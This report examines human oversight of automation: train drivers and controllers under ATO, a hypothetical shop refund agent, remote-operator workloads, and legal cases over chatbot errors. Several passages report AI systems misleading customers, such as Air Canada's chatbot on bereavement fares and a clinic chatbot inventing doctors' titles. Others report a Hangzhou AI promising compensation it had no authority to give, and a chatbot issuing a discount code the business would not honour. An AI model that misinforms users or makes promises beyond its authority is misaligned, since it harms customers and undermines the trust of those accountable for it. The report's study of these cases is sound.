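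Dettling and colleagues would rather divide the AI into small units that people can understand and combine themselves. In railway control, selecting the best rerouting strategy would be too large a unit because it hides several trade-offs. Identifying the trains affected by a disruption at a given place and time would be suitable, since a controller can follow the rule and check the list. The controller would set the priorities and decide which units to use. This is an attractive way to preserve understanding, but they have not yet built or tested it, and the controller would have to combine the units under pressure.

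Organisations can also **state the system's limits in advance**. A good reason to do so is that people tend to expect perfection and then overreact to errors, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes. Experiments disagree about the effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), people who knew about an automated target-recognition system's bias trusted it more than people who didn't. But their trust did not differ significantly between a version with few false alarms and one with many, so their trust may have been higher without better matching what the system could do.

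The research on automated driving that Jieun Lee reviews is similarly mixed. In some studies, drivers who had heard about a system's limits trusted it less at first, but in another, a detailed description led drivers to trust the system too much. A warning probably helps most when people can learn from it what to do differently. For example, a team leader can work out which refunds to check from "the agent often misjudges scratches on dark wood", but not from "the agent may make mistakes", which is true of every product.

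A system that shows its uncertainty could make this distinction case by case. If the refund agent marks 200 refunds as 95% certain and its percentages are accurate, about 10 will be wrong. The team leader could then leave most of those 200 alone and spend her time on the ones marked 60%. But if 30 of the 200 are wrong, the label directs her attention away from the errors. The shop therefore has to check the percentages against results before showing them to anyone, and again after every update. Displaying a system's true record might also help people who underestimate it.

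**Rehearsing failures** gives people experience they rarely get in ordinary work. A railway can simulate a failure that most signallers would never meet, and a shop can slip false claims into the team leader's queue. In Jieun Lee's experiments, trust fell after a fault but recovered once the machine worked properly again, so the caution that a rehearsal produces may fade, and staff may need to repeat the rehearsal.

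Planted failures can also mislead overseers about how often a system fails. If the shop plants an error in every fiftieth refund but the agent's real error rate is one in a thousand, the team leader may distrust a good system unless somebody tells her which errors were planted. An organisation can also rehearse only the failures it has thought of. Washington's train operators had trained for the return of automatic driving, but they still needed a new rule once trains began to overrun their platforms.

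Washington also provides recent evidence on **staged release**, in which an organisation extends a system's authority step by step. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line first, so the regulator could check the fixes for the overruns before it approved other lines. Overruns still rose again on the last three lines, so a good record on one line was only partial evidence about another. At Yokkaichi, operators still had some doubts after the gradual handover.

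The calculation for rare failures can help an organisation decide how large each step should be. After 1,000 refunds without an error, a shop still can't rule out an error rate of 0.3%. If it then lets the agent handle 10,000 refunds a week, it should be prepared for up to 30 errors a week. A shop that can tolerate only three should stay at 1,000 refunds a week for longer, and restart the count whenever the supplier changes the agent.

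## Supervising the system and taking control back

Supervising a machine is a different job from doing the work yourself, and some parts of it are harder. A shop that expects up to 30 wrong refunds a week needs somebody to find them. It usually chooses a member of staff who used to handle refunds, assuming that anyone who can do the work can also supervise a machine that does it.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

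An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act in time. For example, Automatic Train Operation (ATO) might not slow a train as it approaches a station. The driver has to see that the train is going too fast for that point on the line and work out whether ATO is braking late or not at all. She then has to choose a brake and apply it while there is still enough track to stop.

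The operator at Fort Totten seems to have reacted, but too late to stop in time, since investigators found the emergency brake button pressed. Small delays matter on a railway. A train at 72 km/h covers 20 metres a second, so a driver who reacts three seconds later adds 60 metres to the about 250 metres the train needs to brake.

A team leader who checks refunds has much more time, but she may never notice a wrong refund, because it can look just like a right one on her screen. More time won't help if she can't see the customer's photograph.

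### Why watching is hard

**Vigilance loss** is a decline in a person's ability to spot rare events as she keeps watching for them. **Underload** means having too little to do to stay alert. They often occur together on a train that drives itself. Mattias Holmgren's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* reviews research in which drivers under GoA2 report more fatigue, and their performance falls during long periods of monitoring. Some railways use vigilance pedals to keep drivers attentive, but a driver can press a pedal on time without taking in the view ahead, and drivers still have trouble staying aware of the situation and ready to respond.

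Brandenburger (2016) describes a more direct test at the German Aerospace Center. Twenty-six train drivers, some using automatic train operation (ATO) and some driving by hand, spent three hours on a simulated high-speed line at 400 km/h. The researchers deliberately gave them little to do. The drivers using ATO reacted more slowly to critical events, but automation did not affect their awareness of the situation, routine performance or how they divided their attention.

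This complicates the usual explanation that bored drivers stop looking. The drivers may have looked in the right places but taken longer to decide or act. However, the experiment had only 26 people in two groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference in attention.

Slower reactions of this kind are part of the **out-of-the-loop problem**, in which people intervene more slowly and less well after a machine has been doing the work. Endsley and Kaber's experiment is also evidence of it, because people recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. A person who has been braking a train by hand knows how the brakes have responded that day, but an overseer who takes over has to find this out while dealing with the problem. A well-known example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot switched off in 2009 after the airspeed readings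 became unreliable. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with bad information, and lost control of the aircraft.

**Mode confusion** is a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is in control. A train driver might wait for the automatic train operation system to brake when it has already disengaged. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* involved a similar mistake. The ship's satellite receiver had lost its signal and was estimating the position from speed and heading, but the officers kept treating the positions as satellite readings.

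Holmgren warns that a poor display can leave a driver unsure whether the train is in automatic or manual mode, but gives no figures for how often this happens. Holmgren recommends displaying the current mode clearly and using warnings that combine sound, light and touch. This should help with mode confusion, but a driver who knows which mode the train is in can still be drowsy.

Remote operation centres may have the same problem. One expert whom Saager and colleagues interviewed suggested giving remote operators monitoring tasks so that they are not idle when the automation runs smoothly. More monitoring seems unlikely to help, because the job is already too passive. Planning the next hour's service or talking to passengers would at least require them to act.

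### Approving, vetoing and answering calls

An organisation can ask its overseers to approve every action, to monitor the system and stop bad actions, or to help when the system alerts them, and these arrangements fail in different ways.

**Approving every action** takes time in proportion to the number of actions. If a shop's agent proposes 600 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the shop needs 20 hours of staff time a day. At ten seconds each, the work takes 100 minutes, but the team leader can do little more than compare the refund with the price of the item. Besides enough time, she needs the authority to refuse refunds and some protection from complaints about the delay that checking causes.

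Approval therefore suits actions that are few, slow and hard to undo. It worked as a temporary stage for the valve program at Yokkaichi, but it could not work for ATO, which adjusts a train's speed far too often for a driver to approve each change.

**Watching and vetoing** lets an action go ahead unless the overseer stops it. She has to see the action coming, have enough time to judge it, and have a control that will stop it. Signallers can't see which route their software will set next, so they have to predict what they might want to veto. A shop can give its overseer time to judge each refund by holding it for an hour before paying it. But if the overseer is distracted or away, everything goes through.

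**Answering calls for help** leaves the overseer free for other work between calls, but only if the system can recognise when it is in trouble and wait safely. The overseer must also be able to work out quickly what has happened. Naumann and Adam (2025) expect remote control of an otherwise automated train to usually last 10 to 20 minutes. They consider giving the controls, on a tablet, to either a train attendant who mainly looks after passengers or a remote operator who monitors several trains. The attendant would have to switch from helping a passenger to driving the train.

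Remote control also needs a working connection. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a trial in which drivers moved trains from a remote centre, with a safety driver on board. The video reached their screens after 150 to 200 milliseconds, in which a train would travel about four metres even at 72 km/h. Drivers unfamiliar with the system found it harder to judge the train's position and braking, so they drove more cautiously. The safety driver had to step in for safety reasons only once, because of a problem recognising a lineside signal.

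A more serious problem arose when 17,500 visitors to a music festival next to the test site overloaded the mobile network, making remote driving impossible. A railway that relies on remote operators therefore needs reserved network capacity, and an operator must always be available to respond. Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) requires that emergency alerts and calls from dispatchers always reach a responsible remote operator, who must answer them.

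### A simulation of Dutch train controllers

Self-driving trains also change the work of the staff who control rail traffic. In another chapter of the same report, Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues describe a simulation that included these staff. It took place in Utrecht, at the facilities of the Dutch rail infrastructure manager ProRail, and covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which serves Schiphol Airport.

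Twenty-six people took part over seven simulation days: seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers. Traffic controllers set routes, manage incidents and talk to drivers. Network controllers oversee a larger area and reroute, replan and cancel trains. Each day's team had two traffic controllers, a network controller and a driver, and a simulation expert filled in for anyone missing.

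The teams worked through the same two scenarios, first with today's railway and then with one on which every train ran under GoA2. In the delay scenario, several trains ran 6, 7 or 10 minutes late and delayed others. The disruption scenario began with ten normal minutes, after which a police intervention held a train at Schiphol and points failed at Diemen Zuid. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

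| Scenario | Role | Workload today | Workload with ATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Delay | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delay | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption | Drivers | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The two groups of controllers had a higher workload with ATO overall (p = 0.01) and in the delay scenario (p = 0.02). The increase in the disruption scenario was not significant. Even with ATO, their average ratings were no higher than the middle of the scale, so they were not, on average, overwhelmed. The drivers' ratings changed little, though only three drivers rated the delay scenario with ATO.

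The extra work came from a mismatch between ATO and Dutch procedures. Today, when a train is late, a traffic controller changes the time at which the software will set its route, but not the planned timetable. An ATO train drives to the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan itself, which they don't normally do. ATO also runs trains to the second, while Dutch traffic control still plans in minutes.

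The railway had delegated driving, and some of the resulting work moved to controllers in another building, who had not handed over any of their own work. A company that asks only the drivers how automation has affected them will miss this.

Better software might remove some of the extra work. The traffic management system in the simulation didn't detect conflicts between trains or suggest solutions. *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate technical demonstration of software that did detect them. The software detected that two trains would need the same stretch of track near Schiphol, with an overlap of about 18 seconds, but it couldn't resolve the conflict by adjusting their speeds. A signaller moved one train to another platform track, and the software confirmed that this resolved the conflict. This is the kind of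 help the controllers said they needed, but the demonstration didn't measure their workload.

Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day (p = 0.045). The traffic and network controllers did not consider the system acceptable for operational use in its current form. Five of the seven drivers accepted that automatic train operation (ATO) might have to become mandatory, at least in some areas, although some said they might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time.

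A few drivers wanted the display to show what ATO intended to do, such as when it would start braking. They reasoned that they would still be responsible for the train and could be blamed for ATO's errors. The information would also help them supervise, because a driver who knows where braking should begin can act as soon as the train passes that point, while one who doesn't know has to wait until the train is clearly going too fast.

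The simulation has several weaknesses:

- ATO always came second, so its effect is hard to separate from tiredness or practice. Participants said the ATO sessions were easier because they already knew the scenarios. Practice should therefore have lowered their workload, which makes the increase harder to dismiss, but tiredness could have raised it.
- The drivers were test drivers with earlier experience of ATO, and most of the controllers didn't know the area.
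- The software was immature and sometimes failed during the sessions, which may have increased workload and reduced trust.
- The teams did not face any emergencies, and because of the technical problems the researchers didn't analyse performance. Nobody knows whether the busier controllers made worse decisions.

The results are good evidence that this version of ATO did not fit this control room, but much weaker evidence about a finished system.

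### How many trains one person can look after

A railway with remote operators has to decide how many trains to give each of them. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula:

(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls too far. Interaction time is how long a person spends on the robot each time they attend to it.

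On a hypothetical railway, trains run for an average of 55 minutes and then need 5 minutes of help. The formula gives 60 / 5, or 12 trains per operator. This would keep the operator busy every minute of her shift, and it works only if no two trains need help at the same time.

Real trains would not take turns. Each needs help one-twelfth of the time, so if their needs are independent, the chance that at least two of the 12 need help at once is

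1 − (11/12)¹² − 12 × (1/12) × (11/12)¹¹ ≈ 0.26

This happens 26% of the time with 12 trains and 8% of the time with six. The calculation assumes that every train gets help immediately. With only one operator, the second train has to wait, and a third may break down in the meantime. The table accounts for these queues, assuming that running and help times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions).

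| | 12 trains | 6 trains |
|---|---|---|
| At least two need help at once, if all get it immediately | 26% | 8% |
| At least two are out of action, with one operator | 67% | 19% |
| Average wait before help begins | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |

Halving the number of trains therefore cuts the average wait by about three-quarters. The wait also falls when operators share trains, averaging about one minute if two operators cover 12 trains together, compared with three minutes if each covers six alone. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) similarly found in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that remote supervision of self-driving cars needs fewer staff when it covers a larger region. In their simulations, it needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in each car.

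Studies of robots give some idea of how many machines one person can supervise, but their results don't transfer easily to trains. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites work in which one person could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study of simulated search robots in which the benefits of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and notes that this limit probably depends heavily on the task. In *FleetScape* (2026), a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which took about 5 seconds each, and the others took about 38 or 51 seconds. That works out at roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot.

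A low average workload can also be falsely reassuring. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle small objects would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but rightly warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It suggests staggering the robots' schedules and pausing only the one that needs help. Railways have less freedom to do this because a paused train blocks the ones behind it.

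### When everything needs help at once

The assumption that trains need help independently fails in a disruption. If a power fault stops all 12 trains and each takes the usual 5 minutes, the last one waits 55 minutes for help. If each takes 15 minutes, which is in the middle of Naumann and Adam's range, the last one waits two and three-quarter hours. Sharing operators across a larger region won't help much if a storm hits the whole region.

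In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed answers added to the traffic jams.

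Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The cars were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Controllers on a blocked railway line would have the same problem.

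Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars each. A railway can't copy this ratio because a remote train operator may have to drive the train, whereas Waymo's staff mostly give advice while the car drives itself. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how heavy a workload 43 cars is.

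A railway also has to decide who looks after the other 11 trains while the operator is driving one. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, repeats an open question from earlier research about how many extra operators are needed when one vehicle requires a takeover. The railway could need as many as one for each of the other trains. It could keep trained staff in reserve for takeovers, but it would then save less on labour than if one operator were enough for every 12 trains.

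### Robots that ask for help

Overseers can spend less time watching if the system asks for help before it fails. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) studied how such requests affect trust. Eleven students kept a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot could try to collect an object by itself or ask the student to do it by remote control, and the student could interrupt any attempt. The robot succeeded on 96% of its attempts with easy objects and 75% with objects behind an obstacle.

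After each of 60 trials, the students rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale.

| What happened | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 7.37 |
| The robot asked for help | 7.03 |
| The robot failed | 6.60 |
| The student interrupted it | 6.17 |

Students seem to have lost less trust in the robot when it asked for help than when it failed. Their low trust after interruptions is harder to interpret, because they may have interrupted the robot when they already distrusted it.

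The researchers then designed a robot that chose when to ask. The scoring rules explain why the student's trust mattered. The team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked and nothing if the student interrupted, and lost 4 if it failed. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object was therefore worth an average of

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25

This is only slightly better than asking. If students interrupted more than a fifth of such attempts, the robot would score more by asking every time. If we ignore the ball task, an uninterrupted attempt at an easy object was worth 2.72, so the robot had little reason to ask about those.

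The new robot always tried easy objects alone. It asked for help with hard ones when it estimated that the student's trust was low, or when she was doing badly at the ball task, which suggested that she was watching the robot closely. Five new participants worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 65.75 with the new robot and 57 with the other. Participants interrupted the new robot 16 times and the other 23 times.

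Five people are too few to establish how large the benefit is, and a request did little harm to the team's work because the robot could wait. The design also has a drawback for safety, because the robot was least likely to ask when the student trusted it and was absorbed in the other task, which is also when she was least likely to catch a failure. A railway or factory would do better to base requests mainly on the difficulty of the task and the harm a failure could do, and use the overseer's workload to time requests that can wait.

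### How far to take people out of routine decisions

The case for removing people from routine decisions is strongest when the system is very reliable, because a person can then add more mistakes than she prevents. Suppose an automated system gets 10 of 10,000 refunds wrong. A reviewer who catches six of these but wrongly stops 1% of the correct refunds will prevent six errors, create about 100, and delay everybody else's refund. Removing her from these decisions would free her for cases that need judgement and spare her a dull job that people do badly.

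A supervisor who often stops an automated system unnecessarily may still be worth keeping if the errors she prevents are serious enough. On a railway, 100 unnecessary stops might be acceptable in order to prevent six collisions. People can also catch problems that the system doesn't detect and so doesn't flag. Those who stay involved get some practice and know more about the current situation when they have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that people who rarely have to step in get less practice and so are less prepared when they do.

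Much of the disagreement depends on whether the system can stop safely and wait. The refund agent can, so the shop has little reason to have anyone watch it all day. The shop can instead have the team leader review the doubtful claims, the large ones and a random sample of the rest.

GoA2 is more awkward because the driver may have to act within seconds but has little to do until then. A railway could give her more of the driving, or add equipment that detects obstacles and stops the train without her. Telling her to watch more closely is cheaper, but people find that the hardest part of the job.

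## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Telling an overseer to watch more closely also makes it easier to blame her when she misses something. Whether the blame is fair depends on what she could have seen and done at the time, and on what people mean by "responsible", which has at least four meanings.

### One bad weekend

Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund agent installs an update on a Friday night. The new version mistakes cracks in dark lamps for ordinary wear, and over the weekend it refuses 40 valid claims. The shop has told the team leader to review the agent's decisions, but it makes 600 a day, so she spends about ten seconds on each and lets all 40 refusals through.

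Anything that made a difference to an outcome is causally responsible for it, whether it is a person, a program or a storm. Here, the update, the team leader's quick checks and the manager's decision to allow only 100 minutes a day for them all made a difference.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. The team leader had to catch bad decisions, the manager had to give her enough time to do it, and the supplier had to test its updates.

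Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have acted differently. An overseer with ten seconds per decision probably has too little time to understand what is happening or to act differently.

Legal responsibility concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty. The shop owes these customers a remedy because it sold them broken lamps, even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

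In this case the agent caused the refusals, the team leader's job was to catch them, and the shop has to pay, but it isn't obvious that anybody deserves blame. A manager who says "the team leader was responsible" may be describing her role correctly but blaming her wrongly.

### The responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe a responsibility gap as a situation in which automation makes it difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible. They credit the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could to some extent predict and control. Machines that learn are very difficult to predict and control, so when one does harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

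Matthias's argument is weakest in its claim about prediction. Anyone who installs updates can foresee that one will eventually make something worse, even if nobody foresaw trouble with dark lamps. The supplier could have run the new version on last month's claims first. If it skipped that test, it deserves some blame, however surprising the error was. If it ran the test but last month's claims included only two dark lamps, then everyone may have taken reasonable care and the customers still lost money. That would leave a real gap in responsibility, though a much smaller one than the argument suggests.

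Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had earlier divided the problem into four gaps. The definitions below follow the summary in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023).

| Gap | What is missing | The refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can legitimately blame | Perhaps everyone acted reasonably on what they knew |
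| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand what happened and explain it to each other | The team leader can't tell a customer why the agent took a crack for wear |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from a public agency | Doesn't arise for a private shop, but would for a city's metro |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their obligations, and able and motivated to meet them | The supplier's engineers never thought they owed anything to the shop's customers |

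A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. An agent that explains its decisions would help the team leader answer the customer, but would give the engineers no new reason to test their updates. Making the AI a legal person, as some have proposed, might give the customer somebody to sue, but would not explain the AI's decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both remedies for this reason. They also point out that some causes of the gaps are much older than AI, such as the number of people who contribute to any complex system.

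Other philosophers doubt that AI creates any new responsibility gaps. They have a reasonable case on culpability, because people have always suffered accidents that were nobody's fault. Their case is weaker on active responsibility, where people don't know what they owe to whom. An organisation can do more about this gap than about the others, because it can tell people their duties before anything goes wrong.

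### Answering for the choice to delegate

One reply to the gap argument is that whoever chose to delegate a task answers for the result. The legal maxim behind Norman and Reed's logic, that whoever acts through another has acted himself, supports this view. The shop let the agent refuse claims, saved money by doing so and could have left the decision to its clerks. It can accept that the refusals were its own without first finding out which part of the agent failed.

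This settles who should explain and compensate, but not who is to blame. A shop that checked three months of refunds before loosening its control may have chosen sensibly and been unlucky. The reply is also hard on customers with their own agents. If a customer's shopping assistant orders 30 lamps instead of three, she is the delegator, although she probably knows less about how her assistant works than the shop knows about its refund agent.

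Another reply is that everyone along the chain shares the responsibility. This is more accurate, since the supplier, the manager and the team leader all contributed to the bad weekend. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises a framework for autonomous weapons for concentrating on the operator when many other people can influence what the weapon does. Similarly, people other than the team leader influenced what happened that weekend, and the team leader never saw the update.

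Sharing responsibility can leave the customer worse off. If the supplier accepts 50% of the responsibility, the manager 40% and the team leader 10%, the customer still wants one person to write to and one payment of 40 euros. One of the three should therefore be fully responsible to the customer, and they can argue among themselves about how to divide the blame.

### Meaningful human control

The third reply is to prevent gaps through design. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied it mainly to self-driving cars. Their core idea is that people and institutions, rather than machines, should remain in control of a dangerous operation and morally responsible for it, even when nobody is steering. The theory has two conditions.

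**Tracking** requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. These reasons can be as general as not wanting to injure anyone or as specific as a passenger's wish for a comfortable ride. The refund agent failed this condition because its decisions varied with the lamp's colour, which nobody at the shop considers a reason to grant or refuse a refund. The shop's reason for paying is that the lamp arrived broken.

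Tracking is harder to judge when people want different things. If the supplier, which earns money for each case the agent closes, had tuned the agent to refuse doubtful claims, the agent would follow the supplier's reasons very well. Somebody has to decide first that the customer's claim and the shop's policy matter more, and the shop can't get that decision from the theory.

**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold them morally responsible for its behaviour. The team leader knew that people would come to her, but she knew little about the new version. The engineers knew the new version but didn't expect to answer to anyone who had bought a lamp, so neither she nor they met both parts of the requirement.

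The shop could fix this quite cheaply by requiring notice of every update, running the new version on a few hundred old claims, and naming one manager who reads the results and can restore the old version. She would not control individual refunds, but she would meet the tracing condition.

The theory is more useful for designing an arrangement than for judging one afterwards. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call it a control philosophy, not a theory of how to operate a system. They have developed tables for checking, component by component, whether anyone meets the tracing condition in a given car. But there is little evidence that changing a design on this basis improves anything. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics professor David Abbink says that nobody has yet shown by experiment how changes in the work, the technology or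 the organisation affect people's experience of responsibility. Applying the theory to refunds or robot cells also means extending it from road traffic, where the dangers and the time available are very different.

### Blame for the nearest person

People often look for someone to blame before they look at the chain of events that led to a failure. The human operator can then take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

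TU Delft's interview with Abbink opens with the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida in 2019. Banner had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot ten seconds before a truck pulled onto the road ahead, and the car drove under the truck's trailer at full speed. Tesla holds that the driver is always responsible. Abbink says that in many accidents with semi-autonomous cars, people can't realistically intervene in time.

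Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers of automated cars needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. If a train driver's times varied as much, a train at 72 km/h would travel between 40 and 520 metres before she acted, and it would need another 250 metres to stop. A professional train driver may well respond faster than the car drivers did. Still, a rule that makes her "responsible at all times" would hold her responsible for some failures that she had no chance of preventing.

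Telling people about the problem may not be enough to correct it. According to Abbink, simulation studies at Delft found that people who knew it was unreasonable to hold the driver responsible still said the driver was responsible. He gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how strong this tendency is. The finding makes the Dutch drivers' fear of being blamed for ATO's errors seem less exaggerated.

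Investigators can resist the tendency to blame the operator. After the Fort Totten crash, the NTSB blamed the equipment and WMATA. The operator had pressed the emergency brake button, which was evidence in her favour, but an operator who had no time to react would have left no such evidence. Recording what overseers could see, and when, therefore protects them as well as the public.

Sometimes operators don't know what they are supposed to control. Calvert and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensors fed wrong data to a new automatic control system, and the pilots did not understand the system or know that the aircraft had it.

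### Accountability and control

The work psychologist Gudela Grote and her colleagues propose that, to avoid crumple zones, a person's accountability should not exceed her control. *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems* (Marsden, 2011) summarises a workshop on the subject that Grote organised with Johannes Weyer of TU Dortmund. Abbink gives a similar rule, that responsibility should be in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system. Authority matters because someone may be able to press a stop button without being sure she is allowed to, like the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask.

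An organisation can follow the rule in two ways. It can give the team leader more control, for example by holding refusals for an hour and having her review only the 50 doubtful ones. Or it can leave her job as it is and stop treating missed errors as her failure. The second is cheaper, but the shop must then find another way to catch the errors.

One objection is that the rule brings back the gap. If people answer only for what they control, and nobody fully controls the agent, no one answers for part of the outcome. The rule also seems to let a manager avoid accountability by buying a system she doesn't understand. Both problems are smaller if the rule applies to individuals and the organisation answers for the rest. The manager controlled the decision to buy the agent, how much authority it received and how many people checked it, so she can answer for those even if she didn't predict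 the trouble with dark lamps.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

Courts have started to decide such cases, and so far they have mostly considered the company's responsibility. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept requests after the trip. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and a return for $845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline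 did not pay. It said it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said he never accepted.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, though his description is often quoted as the airline's own argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, so the company was responsible for it just as it was for any other page.

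The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

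Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The decision's figures for fares and taxes give a difference of $670.88, not $650.88, because two of its sums are each off by $10.

The sum was small, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, because it didn't explain how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it never produced. A better prepared company with clear terms might do better. The tribunal did not have to identify an employee at fault, so a customer can win compensation even where the culpability gap remains.

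### Later rulings

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result in Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable in May 2026 for its chatbot's false statements and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the practice's two well-known doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and had given them two other specialist titles that don't exist.

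The practice made nearly the full responsibility-gap argument. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on any of its answers, and that the supplier had trained it only on accurate text from the website. The judges accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but the practice had decided to use the chatbot and could influence how it replied. After the complaint, the practice had quickly added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false claims. The court added that the practice should have foreseen the risk of an invented answer, and also the question itself, since patients considering cosmetic treatment naturally want to know about qualifications.

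A consumer association brought this case, so no patient received damages. The practice must not repeat the claims, or it faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros, and it must pay 260 euros towards the association's costs. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June and could still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. The judges did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with leading questions.

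Later the same month, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that a search engine's AI-generated overviews are the operator's own content. The operator therefore couldn't rely on the legal protection it has for ordinary search results.

A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. A man named Liang asked an AI system about a university and got an answer describing a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, the system generated a promise of compensation if the answer was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. Sixth Tone reports that the court rejected his claim for nearly 10,000 yuan because an AI can't make legally binding declarations by itself and the developer hadn't authorised it to make any. Gowling WLG reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and that the judgment is final. It describes the Chinese approach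 as fault-based and pragmatic about accuracy.

None of these courts treated the AI as a party that could be held responsible. In Canada and Germany this counted against the company, because only the company was left to take responsibility, but in Hangzhou it helped the company, because the AI had no power to make a promise. The cases also differed in that Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares, while Liang asked a general AI system about a university that the AI company did not run.

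A promise from a shop's own refund agent is closer to Moffatt's case. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business that refused to honour a discount code from its chatbot, cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The article applies the American law of agency, which distinguishes actual authority (what a business has allowed its agent to do) from apparent authority (what the business has led customers to believe the agent may do). The 50-euro cap in the shop's payment software sets the refund agent's actual authority. If the agent promises a customer 80 euros in the shop's official chat window, she may still have a good argument that it had apparent authority.

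### The law in the European Union in December 2026

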